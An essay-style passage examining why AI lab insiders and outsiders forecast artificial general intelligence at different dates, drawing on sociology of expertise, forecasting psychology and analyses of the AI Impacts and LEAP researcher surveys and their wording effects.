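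MacKenzie found that people's doubts about missile accuracy depended on their relation to the work. The people who produced the knowledge had doubts because they knew what it was based on. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the figures had few doubts. Doubt was high again among opponents of the programme and supporters of rival weapons. If you plot uncertainty against distance from the work, the curve dips in the middle, and MacKenzie called this dip the certainty trough. His graph sketches the pattern and doesn't show measured values.

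General Curtis LeMay, who led America's nuclear bombers from 1948 to 1957, doubted the missiles that competed with them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *White vs. LeMay* reports that he considered the Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, an extravagant waste. He said it would become reliable only after "long and bitter experience in the field", but he put missiles last among his funding priorities, which would have denied the Atlas that experience.

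LeMay doubted the missile but seems to have been quite sure of his own opinion. Similarly, a critic who is certain that language models will never lead to AGI counts as a doubter on MacKenzie's graph, even though her forecast may have the narrowest range of all.

The researchers who train and test models are the closest match in AI to the guidance engineers. Managers, investors and enthusiastic customers, who mostly see scores and demonstrations, would sit in the trough. Researchers committed to a different approach would be on the far side with LeMay. But MacKenzie was writing about how well an existing machine worked. An engineer may know that a benchmark score is unreliable and still think that AGI is five years away.

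### Distance lends enchantment

Since 1972, Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, has followed the physicists who search for gravitational waves. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he said that in science, as in love, "distance lends enchantment". The further people are from the research, the more clearly right or wrong its results look to them.

Collins explains this through tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by working with others and can't fully write down. If a laboratory fails to reproduce a result, the result may be false or the laboratory may have done the experiment badly. Telling which requires knowing how well its staff did the work, and specialists can argue about that indefinitely. People who read only the published finding see little of this argument. Distance in time has a similar effect, since classic experiments look much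 neater now than historians find they were.

Collins and MacKenzie agree about the people who do the research, but describe outsiders differently. In MacKenzie's account, opponents of a technology doubt it more than its users do, while in Collins's, outsiders become more certain in either direction. If Collins's account applied to AGI, people far from the research would give narrow ranges, some around early dates and some around late ones, and researchers would give wider ranges.

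On Collins's account, job titles are a poor measure of how close someone is to a field. He thinks people can learn a field's unwritten knowledge by talking with its practitioners for years, as he did with the physicists, without ever running an experiment. A policy specialist at a frontier laboratory might therefore understand the research better than an engineer elsewhere who learns about it from papers.

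Collins was close to the work but still guessed wrong about when it would succeed. In that interview, published in May 2015, he said that a clear, sharp signal from the new gravitational-wave detectors would be the least interesting outcome for him as a sociologist, and guessed that he had "no need to worry". The detectors picked up such a signal four months later. Knowing how messy a field is can lead someone to expect success later than it comes, though one wrong guess proves little.

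### When builders grow attached

The main objection to the trough comes from *Seductive Simulations?*, a 2005 study of climate modellers by the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen. She spent time among people who build general circulation models, which simulate the atmosphere on a computer, and interviewed them and the atmospheric scientists they dealt with. According to MacKenzie's theory, the builders should have known the models' faults best, but Lahsen found that they were sometimes worse at spotting them than some users.

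One explanation is that people who have spent years on a model become attached to it. They have reasons to want it to be right, and can start treating what happens in the simulation as what happens in the world. *Mind the hubris* (2022) also lists "model attachment" among four dangers of making mathematical models ever more detailed. Some users, by contrast, compare a model with observations that its builders rarely look at.

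Lahsen also found it hard to distinguish producers from users. Several groups contribute to a large climate model, so a scientist who writes one part relies on others for the rest. Similarly, a person who improves a frontier AI model's training data may know little about how the company tests the model for security flaws, and is in effect a user of her colleagues' results.

Other observers found modellers more modest. The Society for Cultural Anthropology's *A Journey into Model Land*, which draws on conversations in 2019, reports that even people who work closely with climate models recognise that the models are probably wrong. This doesn't contradict Lahsen, because a modeller can sincerely accept that all models are imperfect and still miss a particular fault in her own.

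Attachment to a method could push AGI forecasts earlier or later, because people may overrate the method they know. Those who have spent years on language models may be too ready to believe that such models will lead to AGI, while those who have spent years on a rival method may be too ready to believe that language models won't.

### The inside view

Psychologists have a different reason to expect insiders to be too hopeful. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Daniel Kahneman describes a team he assembled in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. After about a year, when the team had an outline and a couple of draft chapters, he asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to finish a draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

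He then asked one of the team, Seymour Fox, an expert on school curricula, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox thought about 40% had never finished. As far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he rated their team as slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and took eight more years. By then the education ministry had lost interest, and nobody used the book in schools.

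The team had taken the inside view, imagining the steps ahead and adding up the time. Fox's figures gave the team the outside view, which starts from how similar projects turned out. If the successful teams finished at a steady rate between years seven and ten, Kahneman's team should have put its chance of finishing within about nine and a half years at 50%, allowing for the 40% chance that it would never finish.

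Fox had the experience he needed, but he didn't use it until Kahneman asked about it. His own written estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. Experience may not affect a forecast when people think about a project's details and forget how similar ones went.

Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this kind of error the planning fallacy, the habit of making plans that are unrealistically close to the best case. In a 1994 study, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to need about 34 days but took more than 55. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as possible, their average estimate was only about 49 days. The researchers also found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's.

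If building AGI is like writing a textbook or a thesis, staff at frontier labs should predict dates that are too early for the milestones they are working towards, and outsiders should be less prone to this mistake. But nobody knows all the steps to AGI, whereas textbook writers know what a finished textbook looks like. A researcher who lists unsolved problems and can't see how anyone would solve them is also taking the inside view, which will make her date later. She may be failing to account for discoveries other people will make, just as Kahneman's team failed to account for delays.

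The outside view doesn't settle the matter either, because forecasters have to choose which past cases to compare AGI with. Someone who looks at how earlier predictions of human-level AI turned out will probably choose a late date, while someone who looks at how quickly AI has recently mastered one test after another will choose an early one. Fox had a set of very similar projects to draw on, but AGI has no such set, and experts can disagree about the right comparison as easily as about the technology.

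### When to trust an expert's intuition

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how experts go wrong, while the psychologist Gary Klein spent much of his studying experts who do well. They tried to work out where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) concludes that expert intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had a good chance to learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

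Klein's fire commanders meet both conditions. Burning buildings show warning signs before they collapse, and a commander soon finds out if he has misread them. In other research, experienced nurses could tell that a premature baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how they knew. These experts recognise patterns they have met before. Stock pickers also have long experience, but a share's price already reflects public information, which leaves them few reliable clues to learn.

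Many professionals are skilled at part of their job and not at the rest, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail. Such uneven skill can make people overconfident, because success at one task encourages them to trust their judgement on another. Kahneman and Klein mention financial analysts and intelligence officers, who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and very little on long-term ones.

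AI researchers are in much the same position. A researcher who predicts how a change will affect a training run may have the answer within days, and she can check a guess about the next model within months. Some measures of progress, such as a language model's prediction errors, have followed smooth curves for years. Short-range forecasts of AI therefore meet both conditions, prompt feedback and regular patterns, fairly well. But no researcher has seen AGI arrive, so forecasts of its arrival have had no feedback, and nobody has had the chance to learn which signs come ten years before it and which come two years before. Nobody knows whether such signs are regular enough to learn from.

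Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who correctly predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them himself. Similarly, an AI company that expects larger models to work better will spend billions making them larger and better. The progress that follows confirms the prediction, but some of it is due to the spending.

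How confident someone feels doesn't help to tell good intuitions from bad ones. Kahneman and Klein argue that people feel sure when their information forms a consistent story, even if that information is thin or repetitive. An employee who hears the same account of AI progress from ten colleagues has consistent evidence, but much of it may come from the same few experiments. A sceptic whose friends cite the same list of AI failures has the same problem.

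When intuition is unreliable, a simple statistical rule may work better. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, in which such rules beat professionals in 63, did about equally well in 65, and did worse in only eight. One advantage of rules is that they weigh weak clues the same way every time. But building one requires many similar past cases and conditions stable enough for the rule to keep working. Forecasters of AGI have neither, so extending a trend line is less safe than this record suggests.

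### Specialists and the long range

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested specialists' long-range forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and compared them with what happened. The experts did little better than chance on average, and simple rules that extended recent trends were more accurate. People forecasting within their speciality were hardly more accurate than experts from other fields.

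Kahneman and Klein summarise Tetlock's results as showing that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. This slightly understates how much knowledge helped. Tetlock also tested undergraduates who had read only a short briefing, and they did clearly worse than the experts. Some knowledge of a subject helped, but most of the benefit came early, and deep specialisation added little.

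How people thought mattered more. Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who explained everything through one big idea, and foxes, who drew on many ideas and changed their minds more readily. Foxes were more accurate. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own speciality, perhaps because knowing more helped them defend their big idea.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that long-range political forecasting is impossible because too much depends on accidents. The twentieth century would have been very different if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls. Technology may be less chaotic than politics, since the pace of computer improvement doesn't depend on any one person. But wars, export controls and new laws could all hasten or delay AGI, so a forecast of AGI is partly a political forecast. Tetlock's work is a reason to doubt that an extra decade in AI research makes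 someone much better at choosing between 2035 and 2060, though it doesn't favor either date.

### Who joins, who leaves and who gains

Hiring and departures may also make insiders' views differ from outsiders', even if working inside changes nobody's mind. For example, suppose 200 of 1,000 trained researchers expect AGI within ten years, and frontier laboratories recruit a quarter of these believers and a twentieth of the others. The laboratories then have 50 believers and 40 doubters, so about 56% of their staff expect AGI within ten years, compared with 16% of the researchers outside. If half of the doubters leave, the share inside rises to 71%.

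Selection can also work the other way. Some people leave a laboratory because they expect AGI soon and fear it, as Kokotajlo did when he left OpenAI. A survey of AI veterans would also miss the colleagues who lost hope and changed careers. Those who stayed when money was short and the field was unfashionable may have been unusually devoted to its goals.

Money and reputation also influence what people say. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) studied hopes for transplanting animal organs into people. They argued that expectations vary with how close people are to producing the knowledge. Those developing a new technology need to promote it to attract support, but have to step in when the promotion threatens their reputations or investment. Brown and Michael also noted that people tend to revise their memories of past expectations to fit what happened. A researcher who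 says that experience has taught her to distrust predictions may be misremembering those predictions, including her own.

The same pressure exists in AI. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly before large language models became famous. Many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding, but they also worried that hype would harm their research by making people expect or fear too much. Galanos found that well-known people without technical expertise had done much to create the grandest public hopes and fears. This suggests that specialists' claims are less exaggerated than those in the public debate, though the sample is small and limited to one country, and none of the specialists described the pressures at a frontier laboratory in 2026.

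Optimism brings companies investors, customers and staff, while scepticism can bring critics book contracts, speaking invitations and a reputation for seeing through hype. Critics also run little risk of being clearly wrong, since they can go on saying that AGI is far away until it arrives, whereas a company that names a year can be clearly wrong once that year ends.

Loyalty may matter as much as money. Kahneman and Klein admit that their sharpest differences were emotional, and that each had a circle of colleagues who shared and reinforced his attitudes. They still agreed on most questions once they discussed them together. AI researchers who move to a laboratory or a university gain new colleagues as well as new experience, and a survey can't easily separate the effects of the two.

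Incentives don't show that anyone is wrong. Someone with a financial interest in early AGI may have taken her job because the evidence had already convinced her that AGI would come early. Incentives are still a reason to give less weight to a person's opinion and more to evidence that others can check.

### What insiders can see

Laboratory staff can reasonably reply to all of these doubts that they see results before anyone else does. If a company tests a model in January and releases it in July, its staff know the results six months before outsiders do. They also know which ideas failed.

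This advantage should help most with short-range forecasts. Someone who has already used the next model can predict a good deal about what AI will be able to do by the end of the year, but an extra six months of data won't help them much in choosing between 2040 and 2060 as the arrival date for general AI. But if AI is about to take over AI research, as Clark and Amodei expect, the most important evidence would appear inside the companies first, and outsiders might have little time to catch up.

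Private evidence can also make people less confident. Missile test results were among the most closely guarded American secrets, and the engineers who worked with such results had more doubts than the officials who relied on their figures. AI companies announce successes more readily than failed training runs, so their staff should sometimes have private reasons to forecast a later date for general AI.

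Researchers can test whether insiders expect AGI sooner because of private knowledge, selection or incentives. If the reason is unpublished results they have seen, outsiders should move towards the insiders' earlier dates once those results become public. If the laboratories mostly attract people who already believe AGI is near, the gap should remain after everyone has the same information. Comparing insiders' public statements with their anonymous answers would help to show how much incentives matter.

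### What surveys should show

The table shows what survey answers to expect if each theory is right. None of the theorists made these predictions about AI, so the entries are inferences from their work. "Earlier" and "later" refer to the date a person gives for AGI, and "wider" and "narrower" to the range around it.

| Theory | More years in the field | At a frontier laboratory | Further from the technical work |
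|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty trough | No clear effect | Researchers trust test scores less than managers do | Less doubt among committed users, more among opponents |
| Distance lends enchantment | Wider ranges among active researchers | Wider ranges among staff who run experiments | Narrower ranges, around both early and late dates |
| Attachment to one's own method | More faith in that method | Earlier dates among people who build language models | More criticism from well-informed users |
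| Planning fallacy | Little change, unless people consult past cases | Earlier dates for the laboratory's own goals | Later dates |
| Intuition without feedback | Perhaps narrower ranges, but no more accurate over decades | More accurate about the next model only | About as accurate over decades, if well informed |
| Selection | Earlier dates, if doubters have left the field | Earlier dates, even among new recruits | Later dates |
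| Incentives | No clear effect | Earlier dates in public than in anonymous answers | Later dates in public from well-known critics |
| Unreleased results | No clear effect | Different dates from outsiders', until the results come out | Dates that follow the insiders' after a delay |

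## Surveys of AI researchers and how wording changes the answers

Surveys can test these theories only if the answers reflect what researchers believe and not just the wording of the question. In the largest series of surveys, the pooled date for machines that can do every human task moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. Asking about occupations instead of tasks gives a date more than 50 years later.

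### How AI Impacts gets its dates

AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions each time. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes the 2023 round, which 2,778 people answered. All had published in the previous year at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal. The 2022 round covered only two of the conferences and had 738 respondents.

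*FAQ*, Grace's 2025 defence of the method, explains how the team tried to avoid hearing only from people with strong opinions. They wrote individually to about 20,000 authors, offered payment, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% took part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even the most skipped question, about how soon machines could do the job of an AI researcher, had a 90% response rate.

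AI Impacts asks a random half of respondents how many years it will be until HLMI has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having arrived. It asks the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person gives three points on a curve showing the probability that HLMI has arrived, which rises towards 100% over time.

The researchers then fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's points and average the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that the milestone arrives by year t, the pooled probability among n people is

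F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%.

Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few people gave enormous numbers that distort the mean. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how long it would take for full automation of labor (FAOL) to become 50% likely, and the median answer was 70 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the data and found that the mean was about 784,000 years.

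A gamma curve can pass exactly through two points but usually not through three, so it sometimes distorts a respondent's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. Adamczewski tried curves that pass through all three points, and the pooled result hardly changed.

Averaging the probabilities has a larger effect. Suppose five researchers put the chance of FAOL by 2060 at 0%, 1%, 4%, 50% and 95%. The average is 30%, though the middle researcher said 4%. A confident minority can pull the pooled curve up in the early years, and a minority of firm doubters can hold it down later. Both happened in the 2023 survey. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of FAOL answers near 0% and another near 100%. Some respondents doubted that FAOL would arrive even within several centuries, and the pooled curve does not reach 80% until 2843.

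### How the dates have moved

AI Impacts collected responses to its latest survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The table includes these results, as reported by the Hungarian business news site Portfolio (2026), alongside those from Grace and colleagues.

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
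| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round. The difference is probably due to rounding, because Grace and colleagues also describe the 2022 forecast as 37 years away, which would be the summer of 2059 when counted from the summer of 2022.

In 2016 the pooled forecast put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away, and by the end of 2024 it was 18 years away. Eight years of that 27-year drop were time that had passed, and the other 19 came from a change in the forecasts. The predicted date moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in the 15 months or so to October 2023, a period in which ChatGPT came out and AI became a public issue, and another five years earlier in the 14 months after that.

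Different people answered each time, so the series doesn't show individuals changing their minds. The larger pool of authors in 2023 probably didn't cause the jump, since people from the newly added venues had similar opinions to the rest.

Expectations about more concrete achievements moved much less. AI Impacts also asks when AI will be able to do particular tasks, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model on its own. Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted dates for the 32 tasks in both rounds moved earlier by one year on average, though 11 of them moved later. Opinions about what would follow HLMI stayed almost the same. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI.

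### Tasks or occupations

The pooled date for FAOL was more than half a century later than the date for HLMI in all four rounds, even though an occupation is only a bundle of tasks. AI Impacts assigns respondents to questions at random, so the gap can't have come from asking more sceptical people about occupations.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point out that the questions differ in other ways. Only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, people forecast when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also name an occupation that they expect to be among the last to be automated, so they have just been thinking about a hard case when they answer the FAOL question.

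Articles that give a date from the 2023 survey mostly give the earlier one, for HLMI. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Years or probabilities

Forecasts for the same milestone also change depending on whether the survey asks for years or probabilities. In 2023, people asked for the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of arriving put the 50% mark at 17 years, while those asked for its chance of arriving by a given year put it at 34. The median answers in Adamczewski's analysis show the same effect before any curve fitting.

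| Milestone | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years | Chance over a longer period |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL | 70 | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

A researcher with a settled forecast would give the same one whether asked when high-level machine intelligence becomes 50% likely or how likely it is within 20 years. If she answers "in 20 years" to the first question, she should answer 50% to the second, but the median answer to the second was 30%.

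Effects this large suggest that many researchers had no firm date in mind until AI Impacts asked for one, and then based their answer on whatever the question brought to mind. Most had not studied the subject closely. Grace reports that only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than people. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on the date "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree.

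He still thinks a combined figure is useful. He gave tasks and occupations equal weight and took the median probability for each year instead of the mean, which put the 50% date at 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. The 2023 answers can produce a date of 2047, 2073 or 2116, depending on which questions an analyst uses and how the answers are combined.

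AI Impacts also took a less direct approach, asking researchers how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. If an area covered a third of the distance in ten years, the rest would take another 20 at the same speed. In 2023 the median projection from these answers was 19 years, which is close to the direct forecast of 24 years for HLMI and very far from the 93 years for FAOL. However, the projection is for human-level performance in one area of AI, and an area can reach that level long before machines can do everything.

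The surveys are better evidence of how opinion changes than of when HLMI will arrive. If a phrase leads people to give later dates, it should do so in every round, so the change between rounds will still show. In 2023, even researchers given the wording that produced later dates put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both wordings combined in 2022. Comparisons between groups of researchers can also be informative if both groups answered the same question.

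The surveys also show that opinions vary widely, though the usual graphs make this easy to miss. AI Impacts draws a narrow 95% confidence band around the pooled curve. The band shows how precisely the survey has measured the average, and it shrinks as more people reply, however much they disagree. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, the middle half of respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere between 1% and 60%. Some of that spread comes from combining answers to differently worded questions.

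### Whether scaling is enough

In the March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, but they may still have expected AGI soon from other approaches.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that scaling is enough to reach AGI, and is sure that AGI will arrive within ten years if it is. If scaling is not enough, she thinks AGI needs a new idea, and she gives even odds that someone will find it and make it work within ten years. Her total probability of AGI within ten years is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. She would count among the 76%, yet her median date would be less than ten years away. Sutskever and LeCun hold views of roughly this kind.

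It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. Someone who adds reinforcement learning, memory and software tools to a language model could call the result scaling or something new. Two researchers who expect the same developments might therefore give opposite answers.

The AI Impacts survey of December 2024, a few months earlier, gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. Both results can accurately describe what researchers think if many of them expect the missing ideas to be found within about two decades.

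### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys many of the same people. Its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so not all of them are insiders. The institute puts the same questions to the public and to superforecasters, who have a record of accurate forecasts on general questions but usually no technical background in AI.

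The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the April and May 2026 round, which used a demanding definition of AGI. The system must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also be able to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

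In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 22.3% of researchers said that AGI already existed, but the poll used a less demanding definition than LEAP's. According to Playtech, the poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. A system could meet that definition and still fall short of LEAP's in hundreds of occupations.

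The median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying the other figures by 0.8 gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the probability rises evenly from 2050 to 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This estimate is approximate because it treats the medians of separate answers as one person's forecast.

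LEAP's date is later than the 2042 date AI Impacts found for HLMI, even though LEAP's milestone is easier in most respects because it excludes physical work and lets machines cost more than people. The later date must come from something else, such as who answered, how the institute worded the question or how it combined the answers.

One difference is that the institute asked LEAP's panellists to forecast their own judgment, namely when more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. Arguments about the definition could delay agreement for years after a suitable system came out, and excitement about a new model could bring it forward.

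In an earlier report, the Forecasting Research Institute had presented the result of a similar question as an ordinary probability, and it changed the text after readers objected. A comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* quotes the new version, in which the average expert thinks that 23% of panellists will say that AI in 2030 most closely matches a "rapid" progress scenario. This is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress, because someone who is sure that progress will be slower might still expect 23% of her colleagues to choose "rapid".

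LEAP can track how individuals change their minds, which the AI Impacts surveys can't. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual forecasts changed much more than these averages, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than one point and 11% lowering theirs by more than one point.

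Vague definitions can't explain all the disagreement among the panel's experts. In 2025 they estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. The standards for a mathematical proof are much clearer than those for AGI, yet Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at only 30%.

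### Whose opinions are missing

For its latest round, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. A response rate like this is not unusual for a survey this large, but it can bias the results. In 2023, for example, people who took their first degree in Asia tended to expect HLMI sooner but were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to reply, which would make the pooled date slightly too late.

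Staff at frontier laboratories are probably under-represented too. According to Portfolio, the AI Impacts researchers think so because these companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its sample. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the laboratory staff, so the under-represented staff may well expect HLMI sooner.

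Adding more laboratory staff to the sample might not change the average much. Suppose they put the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 80%, everyone else puts it at 50%, and they make up 2% of the sample when they should make up 10%. Correcting their share would raise the pooled probability from 50.6% to 53%. Their absence matters much more to someone who thinks laboratory staff are better informed than other researchers and that their answers should get extra weight.

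The answers were also already old when they were published. AI Impacts collected them a year before Karpathy handed most of his coding to agents, and some respondents have probably changed their minds since.

Opinion surveys can't show whether any group, including laboratory staff, is right about when general AI will arrive. A larger sample gives a more precise average, but if most researchers make the same mistake, the average will reflect it. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and Grace advises treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

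## Whether survey and interview answers differ with experience

If building AI makes people sceptical about general AI, researchers who have worked on AI for longer should expect general AI later. Grace and colleagues found no sign of this in the AI Impacts survey of October 2023, the largest direct test. Neither a respondent's years in the field nor her citation count made a significant difference to when she expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But the test was weak, and forecasts differ more by where people studied, which conferences they attend and who employs them.

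### Years in the field

Grace and colleagues sorted respondents into quarters by how long they had worked in their field and drew a pooled HLMI curve for each quarter. About 1,700 people answered the HLMI question, but this comparison includes only 208 of them, in groups of 36 to 65. The comparison by citations includes 229. A real difference between groups this small can easily look like chance.

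The survey's other results give a rough idea of how large a difference these groups could have revealed. Among the people AI Impacts asked for years, the average wait until a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. (This average leaves out the most extreme answers.) An interval of that width implies a standard error of about 2.5 years. The standard error of a difference between two groups is

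SE = s × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and s measures how much individual answers vary. The 2023 group had 875 people and the 2022 group roughly 230, which makes s about 34 years. The first and last quarters by experience had 65 and 59 people, so for them

SE = 34 × √(1/65 + 1/59) ≈ 6 years

Two groups of this size would have to differ by about 12 years for the result to count as significant. The survey would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true gap of about 17 years, but would miss a true gap of ten years about six times in ten. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because each quarter mixes people who gave years with people who gave probabilities, which adds variation.

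The survey is therefore good evidence against a very large effect. Grace and colleagues would almost certainly have detected a gap if veterans expected HLMI 30 years later than newcomers did, but they could easily have missed a difference of a decade in either direction.

The survey also provides little information about people with very long careers. The median respondent had worked in her area for five years, so had started around 2018, when deep learning already dominated the field. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee.

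Another breakdown of the answers suggests that more years in the field may make people calmer. Among all respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance that HLMI would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction. The figure was 54.4% among those with five or more years in their field, 51.4% among those with ten or more and 48% among those with 20 or more. But this question was about how HLMI would turn out, and someone can expect it soon and think it will be harmless. The pattern also doesn't clearly extend to people's standing in the field, since 56.3% of those with more than 10,000 citations gave such an answer, almost the same as among all respondents.

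### Where people studied

Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. This comparison is much more reliable than the one by experience, because the two groups had 624 and 985 people. By the same calculation as before, a comparison of groups that size has a good chance of detecting a gap of only five years. In the 2016 and 2022 surveys, researchers who had studied in Asia also gave earlier dates than those who had studied in North America. In 2016, the first group gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years, while the second gave a 50% chance within 74 years.

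In the largest survey of AI researchers, the clearest difference in forecast dates is by place of study, which has no obvious connection with how much AI anyone has built. Technical knowledge seems unlikely to explain the gap, because machine-learning researchers on different continents read the same papers, submit to the same conferences and use much the same software. The cause might be attitudes to technology in general, or what teachers and colleagues think it is sensible to expect. Place of study could also be a proxy for something else, such as age or choice of research area.

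### The area each researcher knows best

AI Impacts also asked people about the part of AI they had worked in longest. In 2023, 60% said it had progressed faster in the second half of their time there, and 17% said it had progressed faster in the first half. The split was 67% to 10% in 2016 and 56% to 18% in 2022. Most respondents therefore thought their area was speeding up. But someone with five years in an area in 2023 was comparing roughly 2018–2021 with 2021–2023, and people remember recent advances better than older ones.

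The survey's projection of about 19 years to human-level performance comes from the same questions, and it may be too long. Grace and colleagues divided a respondent's time in an area by the fraction of the distance to human-level performance covered in that time, which gives the total time from when the respondent started. If the 19 years is the direct result of that formula, a typical respondent with five years in an area should expect human-level performance there about 14 years after the survey, or sooner if progress accelerates.

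Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, got very different answers to a similar question. For some years, he asked experienced AI researchers he met how far their own area had come towards human-level ability in the previous 20 years. He reports in *The Age of Em* (2016) that they typically said 5 to 10% of the way, and that most had noticed no acceleration. At that rate, covering the full distance would take 200 to 400 years.

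Hanson's respondents estimated that their areas covered between a quarter and a half of one percent of the distance each year. Covering the whole distance in 19 years would take about 5% a year, which is 10 to 20 times as fast. Hanson's respondents were also much more experienced, so the contrast at first looks like good evidence that long experience makes researchers more sceptical.

Hanson's evidence is weaker than it looks. He spoke to only a dozen or so people he happened to meet, and he began asking before deep learning transformed speech recognition, computer vision and translation. The same veterans might have answered quite differently in 2023. Newcomers also tend to join fast-moving areas, so a survey full of recent arrivals will mostly reflect progress in those areas, while people who have spent 20 years on one problem are more likely to be working on one that has proved hard to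 solve. In that case, the link between long experience and low estimates would be due as much to slow progress keeping people on the same problem as to experience lowering their estimates.

### People's own jobs

AI researchers seem sceptical about machines doing their work. Of the four occupations in the AI Impacts survey, respondents expected AI researchers to be automated last, after surgeons. When asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated, more people chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers) than in any other category, including the sciences (77) and medicine (56).

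Respondents may see difficulties in their own work that they overlook in a surgeon's. Surgeons have not ranked the same four jobs, but they might well put surgery last. The respondents' ranking might still be correct, since machines that could do all AI research would probably help to automate everything else soon afterwards.

Evidence from other occupations is similar. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) began surveying people who use Claude, its AI model, and linking their answers to their usage. The New Indian Express's *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most* reports that, among about 9,700 users, those with at least 15 years' experience thought AI could do about ten percentage points less of their work than those in their first year.

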